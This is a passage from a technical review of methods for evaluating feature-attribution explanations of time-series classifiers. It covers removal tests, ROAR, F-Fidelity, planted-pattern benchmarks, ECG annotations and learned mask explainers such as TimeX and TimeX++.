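In the two-class datasets, the gap between the classes ranges from about 0.10 to 0.58, and the value for the worse class is always close to zero. The test therefore evaluates explanations for the better class but provides almost no information about those for the worse class.

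The same explanation may apply to KernelSHAP's recurring count of 1,743 flipped labels on FordA. That count is close to the size of one class, which makes up 48.7 percent of the 3,601 training series, or about 1,754.

Baer and colleagues found that the replacement strategies with the best averages often had the largest class gaps. This is partly arithmetic, because if one class stays at zero under every strategy, the gap is always twice the average, and a strategy with a higher average must also have a larger gap. Still, someone who picks the strategy with the highest average may only be picking the one with the largest effect on a single class.

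The replacement value can reverse the result. On Wafer with InceptionTime, occlusion has the highest mean of the five methods (0.278) when the replacement is zero. With normal noise, its mean is −0.204, which would ordinarily suggest that the ranking is closer to backwards.

No constant replacement value solves the problem either. On FordB with InceptionTime, the worse class's mean for occlusion is 0.039 when the replacement value is 0.5, 0.015 when it is 0, and −0.076 when it is −1. On both Ford datasets, the adjusted scores never exceed 0.04. The best constant also varies with the dataset and the network.

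Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks learn to associate certain values with certain classes, and the sensitivity to the constant supports this. Another possible explanation is that a classifier that detects anomalies outputs "no anomaly" whenever it finds none. Nothing in a normal series would then support the label, and replacing parts of the series would change the output only if the replacement created an anomaly. A score near zero would be correct for that class, and penalizing the explanation for it would be unfair. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, 2025) investigates the cause with synthetic series.

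The adjusted score is thus a warning, and it can be a weak one when there are many classes. If six classes score 1 and a seventh scores 0, the adjusted score is still 0.71. Reporting each class separately, which Baer and colleagues also recommend, is simpler and loses no information. Separate reporting matters most for unbalanced data. About 89 percent of Wafer's test series belong to one class. Without balanced sampling, the class means of 0.540 and 0.016 in the table would average about 0.48 if the common class had the higher mean, and about 0.07 if the rare class did.

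Recent papers often report several replacement rules. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) gives scores under three. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) also uses three, for a classifier whose inputs at this stage are lists of proportions that add up to 1. Zeros don't add up to 1, so the paper also tries equal proportions and the training average, which do. This is sensible, but agreement between rules can mislead if they share a fault. On FordA, all six strategies left one class within 0.01 of zero for occlusion, so averaging over them would not have exposed the problem.

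### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, for images. ROAR replaces a given share of the pixels in every training and test image, choosing those the attribution method ranks highest. It then trains a new network of the same design on the altered data and measures its accuracy. The altered test images are no longer off-distribution, because the new network has trained on images altered the same way. ROAR requires a lot of computation because each combination of attribution method and removal level needs its own network, which the benchmark trains five times. Comparing five methods at ten levels would take 250 training runs.

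*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that a network trained this way may infer the class from the gaps. Suppose an explainer always marks the start of normal series and the end of abnormal ones. After removal, the position of the gap reveals the class, and the new network can be perfectly accurate without using the heartbeat. This leak lowers the explainer's score when the test removes the marked steps and raises it when the test keeps only those steps. *TimeSliver*'s keep-only test also retrains the network, so the leak could raise an explainer's score there too.

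The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a new network instead of the one being explained. Suppose bursts of noise happen to accompany abnormal heartbeats in the training data, a classifier relies on them, and an explanation correctly marks them. ROAR deletes the bursts from all the data. The new network learns to use the width of the main spike and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test.

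The benchmark paper acknowledges that the evaluated model is not the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR curves partly reflect the structure of the data, however good the model and explainer are. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) argue that two networks can be expected to resemble each other only if they are trained on data from the same distribution, and that removal changes this distribution.

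ROAR's defenders can partly answer this criticism by pointing to large drops in accuracy. If the original network was 95 percent accurate and a well-trained replacement reaches only 60 percent on the remaining inputs, the original must have used something that was removed. But if accuracy doesn't drop, the result is ambiguous, as the benchmark paper acknowledges, because the removed inputs may have been useless or the remaining ones may carry the same information. When inputs are fully redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed. This is a serious limitation for ECGs, because their leads overlap.

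A retrained model can stay closer to the original model if training starts from the original's weights. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proposes adjusting only the classification head, the last part of the network, on the altered data. The earlier layers stay unchanged, and the procedure needs fewer examples and rounds of training than retraining the whole network. But those layers have never trained on gaps, so their outputs may still be off-distribution, and the adjusted head could in principle still learn from the position of the gaps.

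### Training the classifier on damaged series

Turbé and colleagues avoid retraining by exposing the classifier during its original training to the same kind of noise that the removal test later uses. They replace a random share of each batch, from 0 to 80 percent of the series, with standard normal noise in blocks of one to seven steps. If this classifier is also the one in use, the objection to ROAR doesn't apply.

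*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) similarly proposed, for text, training the model itself on inputs with most words randomly removed. It contrasts this with EVAL-X, which trains a separate network on randomly masked inputs. An explanation scored with that separate network might do badly even if it is faithful to the model in use.

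Turbé and colleagues measure the drop in the predicted class's probability as a share of its original value,

$$\tilde S=\frac{f(x)-f(\bar x)}{f(x)},$$

where $\bar x$ is the altered series. They replace only values with positive attributions and plot the drop against the share of the whole series replaced. The area under this curve, $A_{\text{top}}$, should be large when the highest attributions go first. The corresponding area for the lowest positive attributions, $A_{\text{bottom}}$, should be small. Their second metric combines the two:

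$$F=\frac{A_{\text{top}}\,(1-A_{\text{bottom}})}{A_{\text{top}}+(1-A_{\text{bottom}})}.$$

It resembles a harmonic mean but lacks the usual factor of 2, so its highest possible value is 0.5.

They released the code as a library, InterpretTime, and tested six attribution methods on three kinds of network. They used three datasets: a synthetic one, FordA, and a set of 6,877 twelve-lead ECGs, of which 1,857 showed right bundle branch block. The table gives $A_{\text{top}}$ for four of the methods and for a random ranking. DeepLiftShap is a faster way to approximate Shapley values, and Shapley sampling estimates them from random orders.

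| Data and network | Shapley sampling | Integrated Gradients | DeepLiftShap | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, recurrent | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.296 | 0.207 | 0.181 |
| FordA, convolutional | 0.499 | 0.485 | 0.487 | 0.247 | 0.214 |
| FordA, Transformer | 0.650 | 0.438 | 0.330 | 0.272 | 0.248 |
| ECG, recurrent | 0.348 | 0.326 | 0.156 | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| ECG, convolutional | 0.341 | 0.313 | 0.465 | 0.025 | 0.047 |
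| ECG, Transformer | 0.619 | 0.581 | 0.539 | 0.150 | 0.156 |

Shapley sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of data and network, but it also took the most computing. KernelSHAP, which estimates the same quantity in another way, scored below a random ranking in four of the nine. A method's theoretical basis evidently doesn't guarantee a good estimate on series with hundreds of steps.

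Turbé and colleagues also tested whether the size of an attribution is informative beyond its rank. If attributions add up, removing values that hold 30 percent of the positive attribution should cause 30 percent of the drop caused by removing all of them. None of the six methods met this condition. A step with an attribution of 0.1 probably matters more than one with 0.05, but it need not account for a tenth of the prediction.

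A hospital that can't retrain its existing classifier can't use this repair. Turbé and colleagues also write that drops in their test can't come from a shift in distribution. That claim is too strong, because the classifier trained on small blocks of noise at random places, whereas the test may put noise on every main spike at once if the explanation highlights them. It is also unclear whether the training removes class effects. Random noise appears equally in all classes, so the network is less likely to associate it with one of them. But the network must still give some label to a series that is mostly noise, and series that already have that label will look insensitive to the removal.

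Averages can also hide failures within a class. In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) replaced the 15 percent of values that one Shapley-based method ranked highest in a synthetic dataset. The mean drop in probability was 0.66, but in some series the probability barely moved, and the top-ranked points were scattered across the series instead of falling in the short wave that defined the class. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend examining the whole distribution of drops. They note that a small drop can also mean that the series lies far from the boundary between classes, in which case the explanation may be fine.

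### Fine-tuning a copy

Zheng and colleagues' test, F-Fidelity, leaves the original classifier unchanged and fine-tunes a copy on series with up to 10 percent of their values masked at random. Because the masks don't depend on any explanation, the copy can't learn to infer the class from them, and the same copy works for every attribution method.

The test then limits how much it removes. If an explanation marks $s$ of the $N$ values in a series, the test removes a random selection of

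$$r=\min(\alpha s,\ \beta N)$$

of them, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$ by default, and averages the result over 50 selections. A series in PAM, the body-sensor dataset, has 600 steps and 17 channels, or 10,200 values. If the explanation marks 1,000 values, the test removes 500. If it marks 5,000, the test removes 1,020 instead of 2,500. A second score removes unmarked values under the same limit. Both scores measure the loss of accuracy against the true labels, so they inherit the problem with spurious patterns from the previous section.

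To check whether the test works, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to Integrated Gradients explanations. A good test should rank the noisier versions lower. The table gives the correlation between each test's ranking and the known order, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes a random part of the marked or unmarked values but doesn't fine-tune the classifier.

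| Data, network and values removed | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM, recurrent, marked | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PAM, recurrent, unmarked | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PAM, convolutional, marked | −0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PAM, convolutional, unmarked | 0.96 | −0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler, recurrent, marked | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
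| Boiler, recurrent, unmarked | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Boiler, convolutional, marked | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler, convolutional, unmarked | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The −0.78 for plain removal means that the test tended to rank noisier explanations higher. R-Fidelity already corrects this, and it matches F-Fidelity in every row but one. For time series, most of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing less, and at random. Fine-tuning makes a clear difference only for the recurrent network on Boiler, and even there the limit on removal may explain part of the improvement.

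Detecting added noise is also easy, since a test only has to distinguish an explanation from a degraded version of itself. Ranking Integrated Gradients against occlusion is harder, because both may be partly right in different ways and nobody knows the correct order.

The objection to ROAR also applies to the fine-tuned copy, though less strongly. On intact Boiler series, fine-tuning lowered the recurrent network's accuracy from 80.1 to 77.2 percent and raised the convolutional network's from 82.2 to 86.4 percent, so the copies don't behave exactly like the originals. Zheng and colleagues compared copies with originals on images. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, the two mostly agreed on intact images, but they agreed less when fine-tuning used heavier masking. On another image set, their heat maps looked alike. Neither check shows whether a copy of a time-series classifier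 uses the same evidence as the original. Similar accuracy wouldn't show this either, since the two spoken-digit classifiers of Vielhaben and colleagues had almost the same accuracy but used different evidence.

Fine-tuning also does not always make a network tolerant of gaps. With 10 percent of values masked, the fine-tuned copy of the recurrent network on Boiler had an accuracy of 73.2 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for the original. The convolutional copy fell from 86.4 to 63.9 percent, a loss of 22 points, nearly as large as the original's 24. A removal test on the convolutional copy therefore still partly measures the damage caused by masking itself.

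F-Fidelity is at least faster than ROAR. Evaluating two attribution methods on an image dataset took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 seconds with ROAR. The difference grows with each additional method because F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model only once.

### Generated replacements

A test can also fill gaps with something realistic instead of preparing the classifier for them. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) used a generative model to fill in missing parts of photographs and found that the resulting dataset was closer to the original than one with blanked-out pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) goes further by filling the gap with generated content from the class that the classifier ranked second. This is one way to follow Baer and colleagues' recommendation that tests on time series use replacements that push predictions towards different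 classes.

The same paper reports that its image generator handles closely related classes poorly. It also handles isolated pixels poorly, so the test has to work with patches. When more than half of the image is missing, the generator often adds a second object. An attribution over time steps can be as scattered as isolated pixels, so a generator for time series might handle it poorly too.

*Explaining Time Series Classification Predictions via Causal Attributions* (2024) uses a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into data step by step, as its generator to fill in segments. The model has 36 layers and takes 200 steps per sample. Results settled after about 15 samples, so each altered series needs about 3,000 passes through the model. A degradation score with 25 rounds of replacement in each order would need about 150,000 passes for every series explained, while replacement with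 zeros needs none.

A very good generator can mislead the test by restoring the evidence that was removed. Suppose that a classifier labels an ECG abnormal because the main spikes are too wide, and the test removes one of them. A generator conditioned on the neighbouring beats will fill the gap with another wide spike, so the predicted probability doesn't change and the spike appears not to matter. Replacing the spike with zeros would have removed the evidence, but it would also have damaged the series. Generating the replacement from another class avoids restoring the evidence, but the result then depends on whether the generator has learned what distinguishes the classes, which is often what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

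*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026), which explains forecasts instead of labels, acknowledges that any test that alters real inputs depends on judgement calls about the procedure. It therefore adds a benchmark of synthetic series built with the evidence in known positions, so explanations can be scored without replacing any part of the input.

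## Can data with planted patterns supply the right answer?

Researchers can insert the pattern that defines the class into synthetic series, record its position, and score an explanation by how much it overlaps that position. But a faithful explanation shows what the classifier relies on, which can differ from the inserted pattern.

### How researchers make the data

In most planted-pattern datasets, each series is a sum, $x = n + f$, where $n$ is a background such as random noise and $f$ is a pattern that is zero outside a chosen window. The known mask is 1 inside the window and 0 elsewhere. Baer (2026) wrote the Python package *xaitimesynth* to automate this procedure because researchers had been rewriting it for each study. The user picks a background and a pattern for each class, and the package generates the series, stores the masks and computes eight measures of overlap.

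Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, built four datasets of this kind, each with 5,000 training and 1,000 test series. In FreqShapes, a series has one channel and 50 steps, and contains spikes at regular intervals. The direction of the spikes and the interval between them define four classes:

| | Every 10 steps | Every 17 steps |
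|---|---|---|
| Downward spikes | class 0 | class 2 |
| Upward spikes | class 1 | class 3 |

In the synthetic SeqComb datasets, each series has 200 steps and up to two separate stretches of 10 to 20 steps with a rising or falling trend. Class 0 has neither trend, class 1 has two rising stretches, class 2 has two falling ones, and class 3 has one of each. The mask that marks the correct explanation covers both stretches. SeqComb-UV has a single channel. SeqComb-MV has four and places the stretches on randomly chosen channels, so an explanation must find the right channel as well as the right time.

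### Precision, recall and three areas

Precision is the share of marked steps that belong to the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern that the explanation marks. Take the ten-step series with two bumps from the first section, where the pattern covers steps 3, 4, 7 and 8. Suppose an explanation gives step 3 an attribution of 1.0, step 4 0.8, step 5 0.6, step 7 0.4, and the others zero. A threshold turns these scores into a mask:

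| Threshold | Steps marked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 0.4 | 3, 4, 5, 7 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 3, 4, 5 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 3, 4 | 1 | 2/4 |
| above 0.8, up to 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 |

AUP and AUR are the averages of precision $P$ and recall $R$ over all thresholds $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{AUP}=\int_0^1 P(\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad \mathrm{AUR}=\int_0^1 R(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

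In the example, AUP is 0.83 and AUR is 0.55. AUPRC is the area under a plot of precision against recall. Precision is 1, 1 and 3/4 at the first three pattern steps in the ranking. The fourth has a score of zero, so it is added together with all the remaining steps, at a precision of 4/10. The AUPRC is the average of these four values, 0.79.

AUPRC depends only on the ranking of the attributions, but AUP and AUR also depend on their size. Squaring every attribution in the example leaves the ranking and the AUPRC unchanged, but raises AUP to 0.89 and lowers AUR to 0.45. A difference in AUR between two methods can therefore come from how they scale their attributions.

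AUPRC has a different problem. A random ranking scores roughly the share of the input that the pattern covers, which is 10 to 20 percent in SeqComb-UV but only 2.5 to 5 percent in SeqComb-MV. Queen and colleagues report an AUPRC for Integrated Gradients of 0.576 on SeqComb-UV and 0.330 on SeqComb-MV, and part of this drop comes from the lower random baseline.

Methods can also rank differently on AUP and AUR. On SeqComb-UV, Dynamask, which fits a mask to each series, has an AUP of 0.878 and an AUR of 0.103, while Integrated Gradients has 0.816 and 0.287. Dynamask mostly marks the right points, but it gives high scores to very little of the pattern. Queen and colleagues consider AUR less important here because the patterns contain redundant information.

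An early benchmark of this type, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), found that common attribution methods confuse the importance of a time step with the importance of its channels. At an important time step, for example, a method may also highlight channels that carry no signal. The paper's remedy, scoring each time step first and then the channels within it, improved the attributions for most methods and networks, but not for GradientSHAP or SmoothGrad.

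### What the classifier may use instead

Whoever plants a pattern in the data knows where it is, but not whether the classifier uses all of it. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) state in *CENDRe* that their synthetic benchmark assumes the trained network relies on the planted patterns.

On SeqComb, the assumption can fail even for a perfect classifier. The four classes correspond to neither trend, rising only, falling only and both, so a classifier can label every series correctly by checking whether a rising trend occurs anywhere and whether a falling one does. Queen and colleagues write that the classifier must identify both stretches, but when both are rising, this classifier follows the OR rule and either stretch is sufficient. If it responds only to the clearer one, a faithful explanation marks that stretch alone and gets a recall of about one half.

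FreqShapes gives a classifier even more choice about which evidence to use. Two neighbouring spikes are enough to determine the class, so a classifier can ignore the rest. It could also ignore the spacing and use the mean of the whole series. A series of 50 steps fits about five spikes at the short interval and about three at the long one. Five upward spikes raise the mean more than three do, and downward spikes lower it, so the mean could separate all four classes if the noise is weak enough. A classifier could plausibly rely on it, since the heartbeat network of Vielhaben and colleagues seemed to rely heavily on the mean.

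Research on graph networks, which classify parts of a network of linked points, had the same problem. In one common benchmark, the planted pattern is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone was usually enough to produce the correct prediction. It proposes searching for the smallest pattern that is enough and using it as the reference. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a weak classifier may base its predictions on something else entirely, and that trivial baselines can recover some planted answers. The second point probably applies to FreqShapes. If the spikes stand out from the noise, ranking the steps by their distance from the average would find them without using the classifier.

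A mask can also leave out something that a model needs. In the forecasting benchmark of *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, every series contains a repeating cycle common to the whole dataset, and the paper holds that a faithful explanation must omit it. However, each series starts at a random point in the cycle, and the cycle continues into the period to be forecast. A forecaster that isn't given the starting point has to infer it from the series, so a faithful explanation of that forecaster would include the cycle.

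### One answer for every classifier

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general objection in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. A reference fixed for each input is the same for every model, so an explanation can't score higher for following the model it explains. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply the objection to models that make similar predictions by different means, in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. People want explanations partly to tell such models apart, but a method scores best against a fixed answer by giving the same explanation for all of them. On SeqComb, a classifier that counts stretches and one that only checks which trends are present would have the same mask as their "right answer".

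Their alternative, called AXE, needs no reference. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the data points most similar on those features, and checks whether the model's outputs for these neighbours predict its output for the point being explained. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that relied on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and that an attacker had altered to hide this from SHAP or a similar method. AXE rated the correct explanation above the false ones in all ten cases. Of two scores based on perturbing the inputs, one failed in three cases and the other in seven.

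All of these tests used tables of separate features such as age or income, and AXE would be hard to apply to time series. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, so a feature the model doesn't use also scores well if it is closely correlated with one the model does use. Neighbouring time steps are closely correlated, as are overlapping ECG leads. And when a pattern can occur anywhere in a series, steps 60 to 85 of one series are a poor guide to the same steps in another.

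Baer replies that an accurate classifier probably relies on the planted pattern if nothing else distinguishes the classes. Baer grants that this reasoning fails if the generator introduces other differences, such as a different overall spread of values in each class. Makers of these datasets therefore place the pattern at random, so that its position doesn't reveal the class. Queen and colleagues also include a class with no pattern and check that the classifier is accurate. A more direct check would be to train a second classifier only on the time steps outside the mask, with gaps of the same size in every class. If it did better than chance, something outside the planted pattern would also distinguish the classes.

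Such checks can rule out evidence outside the mask, but they can't show how much of the pattern inside it the classifier uses.

### When overlap and removal disagree

If both kinds of test measured faithfulness well, they should mostly agree. Baer's synthetic study, introduced in the previous section as a search for the cause of class-dependent scores, compared them directly. Each series had 150 steps of random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and one pattern at a random place. The pattern was a level shift (a constant increase), a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. The two classes had the same kind of pattern and differed in one of two ways:

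| Contrast | Class 0 | Class 1 | Same in both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | amplitude 1 | amplitude 2 | length of 60 steps |
| Length | 30 steps | 60 steps | amplitude 2 |

Combining four patterns with two contrasts gives eight datasets. Baer trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each. One network reached 72 percent accuracy, and all the others reached at least 90 percent. Baer then used the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion to explain 300 test series per dataset.

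The overlap score was AUPRC, rescaled so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1:

$$\mathrm{AUPRC}'=\frac{\mathrm{AUPRC}-p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the share of the series that the pattern covers. The removal score was the degradation score, with zeros or noise as replacement values. The next table averages the overlap scores over the three methods and two networks.

| Pattern | Amplitude contrast, class 0 | Amplitude contrast, class 1 | Length contrast, class 0 | Length contrast, class 1 |
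|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pulse | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Sine wave | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Trend | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Overlap was better for class 1, which has the stronger or longer pattern, in seven of the eight datasets. The degradation score was better for class 0 in six of the eight. Baer also correlated the two scores across individual series within each dataset and class. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, so an explanation that located the pattern well was hardly more likely to have a good degradation score.

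Baer concludes that the two approaches measure different aspects of an attribution and that researchers should interpret removal scores with care. The level-shift results suggest that the overlap score can also mislead, so it can't be used as the true answer to prove the removal test wrong. With the length contrast, both networks classified every test series correctly, yet the overlap of Integrated Gradients for class 1 was −0.10 on each, slightly worse than chance. Baer suggests that the attribution methods concentrate on the points where the level changes. It would make sense for the network to rely on these points too, since the distance between the two edges is enough to tell 30 steps from 60. The mask counts all the steps between the edges as evidence, so an explanation that marks only the edges gets a low score even if the network uses nothing else.

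The attribution methods also give different results on these networks. On the ResNet, the plain gradient had an overlap of 0.48 for the same class. High overlap also doesn't require an accurate classifier. The gradient's highest overlap in the study, 0.75, came from the network with 72 percent accuracy.

The datasets may also contain a shortcut. Baer standardized all the series before training. If this was done separately for each series, the level of noise outside the pattern depends on the class. A level shift of amplitude $A$ over 40 percent of the series raises the variance from 1 to about $1+0.24A^2$, which is 1.24 for class 0 and 1.96 for class 1 under the amplitude contrast. Standardizing then reduces the standard deviation of the background noise to about 0.90 in class 0 and 0.71 in class 1. A network could use this difference, and scoring against the mask would count every background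 step it used as an error.

The removal scores also have problems. Under the length contrast, the test replaced 30 steps for class 0 and 60 for class 1, which matters because the degradation score depends on when the test stops. For amplitude, removing part of a strong pattern should make it look like a weak one, so class 1 predictions should be easier to overturn. The removal scores mostly show the opposite, which suggests that they partly reflect something other than the loss of the planted evidence.

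The study therefore gives good reason not to substitute either score for the other. It can't show which score measures faithfulness better, because nobody established what the 16 networks based their classifications on.

### Taking the answer from the classifier

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model. They try to identify the features that influence the model and use these as their reference.

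One method builds time series from computer-generated pictures of birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. Each series records the distance from the bird's centre to each point on its outline, in up to 1,251 steps. To measure how much the wings matter, the method deletes them from the picture, converts the new outline into a series and runs the trained classifier again. The change in the output is the importance of the wings, and every step that traces the wings receives this value. Because the deletion happens in the picture, the new series still traces a complete shape, without the abrupt jumps that replacing those steps with zeros would create.

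The classifier was not very accurate, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63. This matters less here than with a planted mask, because the reference reflects how the classifier behaves, even when its predictions are wrong. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored each explanation's similarity to the reference, with 1 being a perfect match. RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks, scored 0.522. LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, scored 0.442, and KernelSHAP scored 0.007.

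Deleting one part at a time is still a form of occlusion, so if the beak or the tail alone is enough for the classifier, both get an importance of zero, as under the OR rule. The approach also needs data whose parts can be deleted cleanly at the source, so it can't be used on recorded heartbeats.

### Evidence without a place

Overlap scores can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones when the evidence isn't confined to particular time steps, as with the frequency of a sine wave that runs through the whole series. The mask then covers every step, so every explanation has perfect precision, and because $p$ is 1, the rescaled AUPRC is undefined (0/0).

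Holzapfel and colleagues therefore use masks over frequency as well as time. Their method, which explains a network through recurring patterns in its internal signals, recovered the planted frequency bands in synthetic data. They score overlap by the share of positive attribution that falls inside the mask. In the two-bump example this is 2.2 out of 2.8, or 0.79. They chose this measure partly because it doesn't penalize an explanation when the network uses only part of a pattern. An explanation that marks only one bump scores a perfect 1, which is fair if the classifier uses only that bump. But it also scores 1 if the classifier uses both, so the measure can't detect omissions.

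On real recordings from faulty bearings, the extracted bands included the frequencies that engineers use to diagnose each fault. Nobody planted these frequencies, so this test checks the bands against expert knowledge.

### Expert annotations

ECG benchmarks make the same substitution. Queen and colleagues trained a classifier on heartbeats from a standard arrhythmia database to recognize normal beats and two conduction faults, left and right bundle branch block. Doctors diagnose both faults from the QRS complex, so the team used the QRS interval as the "ground-truth explanation" and located it in each recording with software. They scored explanations only for abnormal beats, because a normal label depends on the absence of a fault, which is harder to locate. *ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also labels QRS complexes as the salient regions of an ECG.

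Planting a pattern at least gives researchers control over the data. With recorded heartbeats, nobody can rule out that other features also predict the label, such as the mean of the signal, the shape of a later wave or noise from a particular recording device. An explanation's overlap with the QRS interval therefore measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

The scores also vary with the classifier, and we can't tell why from the annotation. On this task, Integrated Gradients had an AUPRC of 0.418 for a Transformer and 0.504 for a recurrent network. The recurrent network's explanations may be more faithful, or the network may rely more on the QRS complex.

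The annotation could serve as evidence of faithfulness if a separate experiment showed that the classifier uses the annotated interval. For instance, one could widen the QRS complex of a normal beat to the width typical of a conduction fault, without changing the rest of the recording, and see whether the prediction changes. One could then replace the rest of the recording with another patient's and see whether the prediction stays the same. If both results held across many beats, an explanation that highlighted other parts of the recording instead of the QRS complex would probably be wrong about the classifier.

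## Do explainers trained to preserve the prediction show what the classifier uses?

If a mask keeps the evidence for a prediction and removes everything else, the prediction should stay the same. Learned explainers therefore train a network to output a mask for each series that changes the classifier's prediction as little as possible. This optimizes something close to sufficiency, but a mask can preserve a prediction without showing how the classifier reached it.

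### From one mask per series to one network

Earlier methods fitted a new mask from scratch for each series. Dynamask (2021) repeatedly blends parts of the series towards a baseline value, checks how the output changes and adjusts the mask. Extrmask (2023) also learns the replacement values.

Queen and colleagues instead train one network that produces a mask in a single pass. Their method, TimeX, took 580 seconds to train on PAM, the body-sensor dataset, and then about one second to explain the 534 test series. Dynamask needed no training but took 102 seconds to explain the same series. At those rates, TimeX takes less total time than Dynamask after about 3,000 series. In *TimeX++*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured explanation times on the much larger Boiler dataset. Dynamask took 3,780 seconds, while TimeX and their successor to it each took less than one second, not counting training.

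### How TimeX works

A classifier network first converts a series into a list of numbers, called the series' representation, then computes class probabilities from that list. TimeX uses both stages, so it needs more access to the classifier than a black-box method does.

TimeX's mask generator gives each value a probability $\pi_{t,c}$ of staying in the series. During training, it draws a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities. TimeX then hides the dropped values from the network or replaces them with noise that has the usual mean and spread for that step and channel. After training, the probabilities serve as the attribution.

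The masks are binary because multiplying a value by a fraction can leave the pattern intact. Suppose the class depends on which of two values is larger, and the values are 10 and 2. A mask of 0.3 and 0.9 turns them into 3 and 1.8. The first is still larger, so the prediction stays the same, even though the second value's mask score is three times the first's.

The masked series goes to a surrogate, a copy of the classifier that trains together with the mask generator. This spares the original classifier from processing off-distribution inputs. To keep the surrogate close to the original, TimeX compares how the two networks arrange a batch of $N$ series:

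$$L_{\text{relations}}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(D(z_i,z_j)-D(z_i^{E},z_j^{E})\big)^2.$$

Here $z_i$ is the classifier's representation of the full series $i$, $z_i^{E}$ is the surrogate's representation of the masked series, and $D$ is cosine similarity. If the classifier represents two heartbeats as similar and a third as different, the surrogate should do the same with their masked versions, but it doesn't have to reproduce the classifier's representations.

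A second term treats the predictions in the same way:

$$L_{\text{labels}}=\sum_{i,j}\big(D_{\mathrm{JS}}(F(x_i),F(x_j))-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(F^{E}(\bar x_i),F^{E}(\bar x_j))\big)^2.$$

$F$ and $F^{E}$ are the class probabilities of the classifier and the surrogate, and $\bar x_i$ is the masked series. The Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is zero for identical probabilities and grows as they become more different. Queen and colleagues want the surrogate's predictions to match the classifier's, but the published formula is a weaker requirement because it only compares pairs of series. For example, a surrogate that swapped "normal" and "abnormal" throughout would have a loss of zero.

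The next table shows how well the masks overlap with the reference answers (AUPRC) when TimeX is trained with one or both of these terms.

| Dataset | Relations only | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.232 | 0.263 | 0.832 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.076 | 0.079 | 0.688 |
| ECG | 0.162 | 0.370 | 0.472 |

On SeqComb-MV, where a random ranking scores between 0.025 and 0.05, either term alone gives masks that are only slightly better than random, perhaps because the surrogate adapts to whatever the mask lets through, so the mask doesn't have to include the pattern. Matching relations matters less on ECG than on the synthetic data. When Queen and colleagues replaced relation matching with a standard loss that pulls each masked series towards its own original in representation space, AUPRC fell from 0.832 to 0.701 on FreqShapes but barely changed on ECG, at 0.477.

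### From the information bottleneck to a penalty on the mask

Liu and colleagues object that TimeX has to copy the classifier and that a copy which behaves consistently need not have the same explanation. Their method, TimeX++, starts from the information bottleneck, a principle for finding a compressed version of an input that still predicts the label. For a masked series $x'$ and a label $y$, it maximizes

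$$I(x';y)-\alpha I(x;x').$$

Mutual information, $I$, is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours masks that reveal the label, the second penalizes masks that reveal much about the series, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

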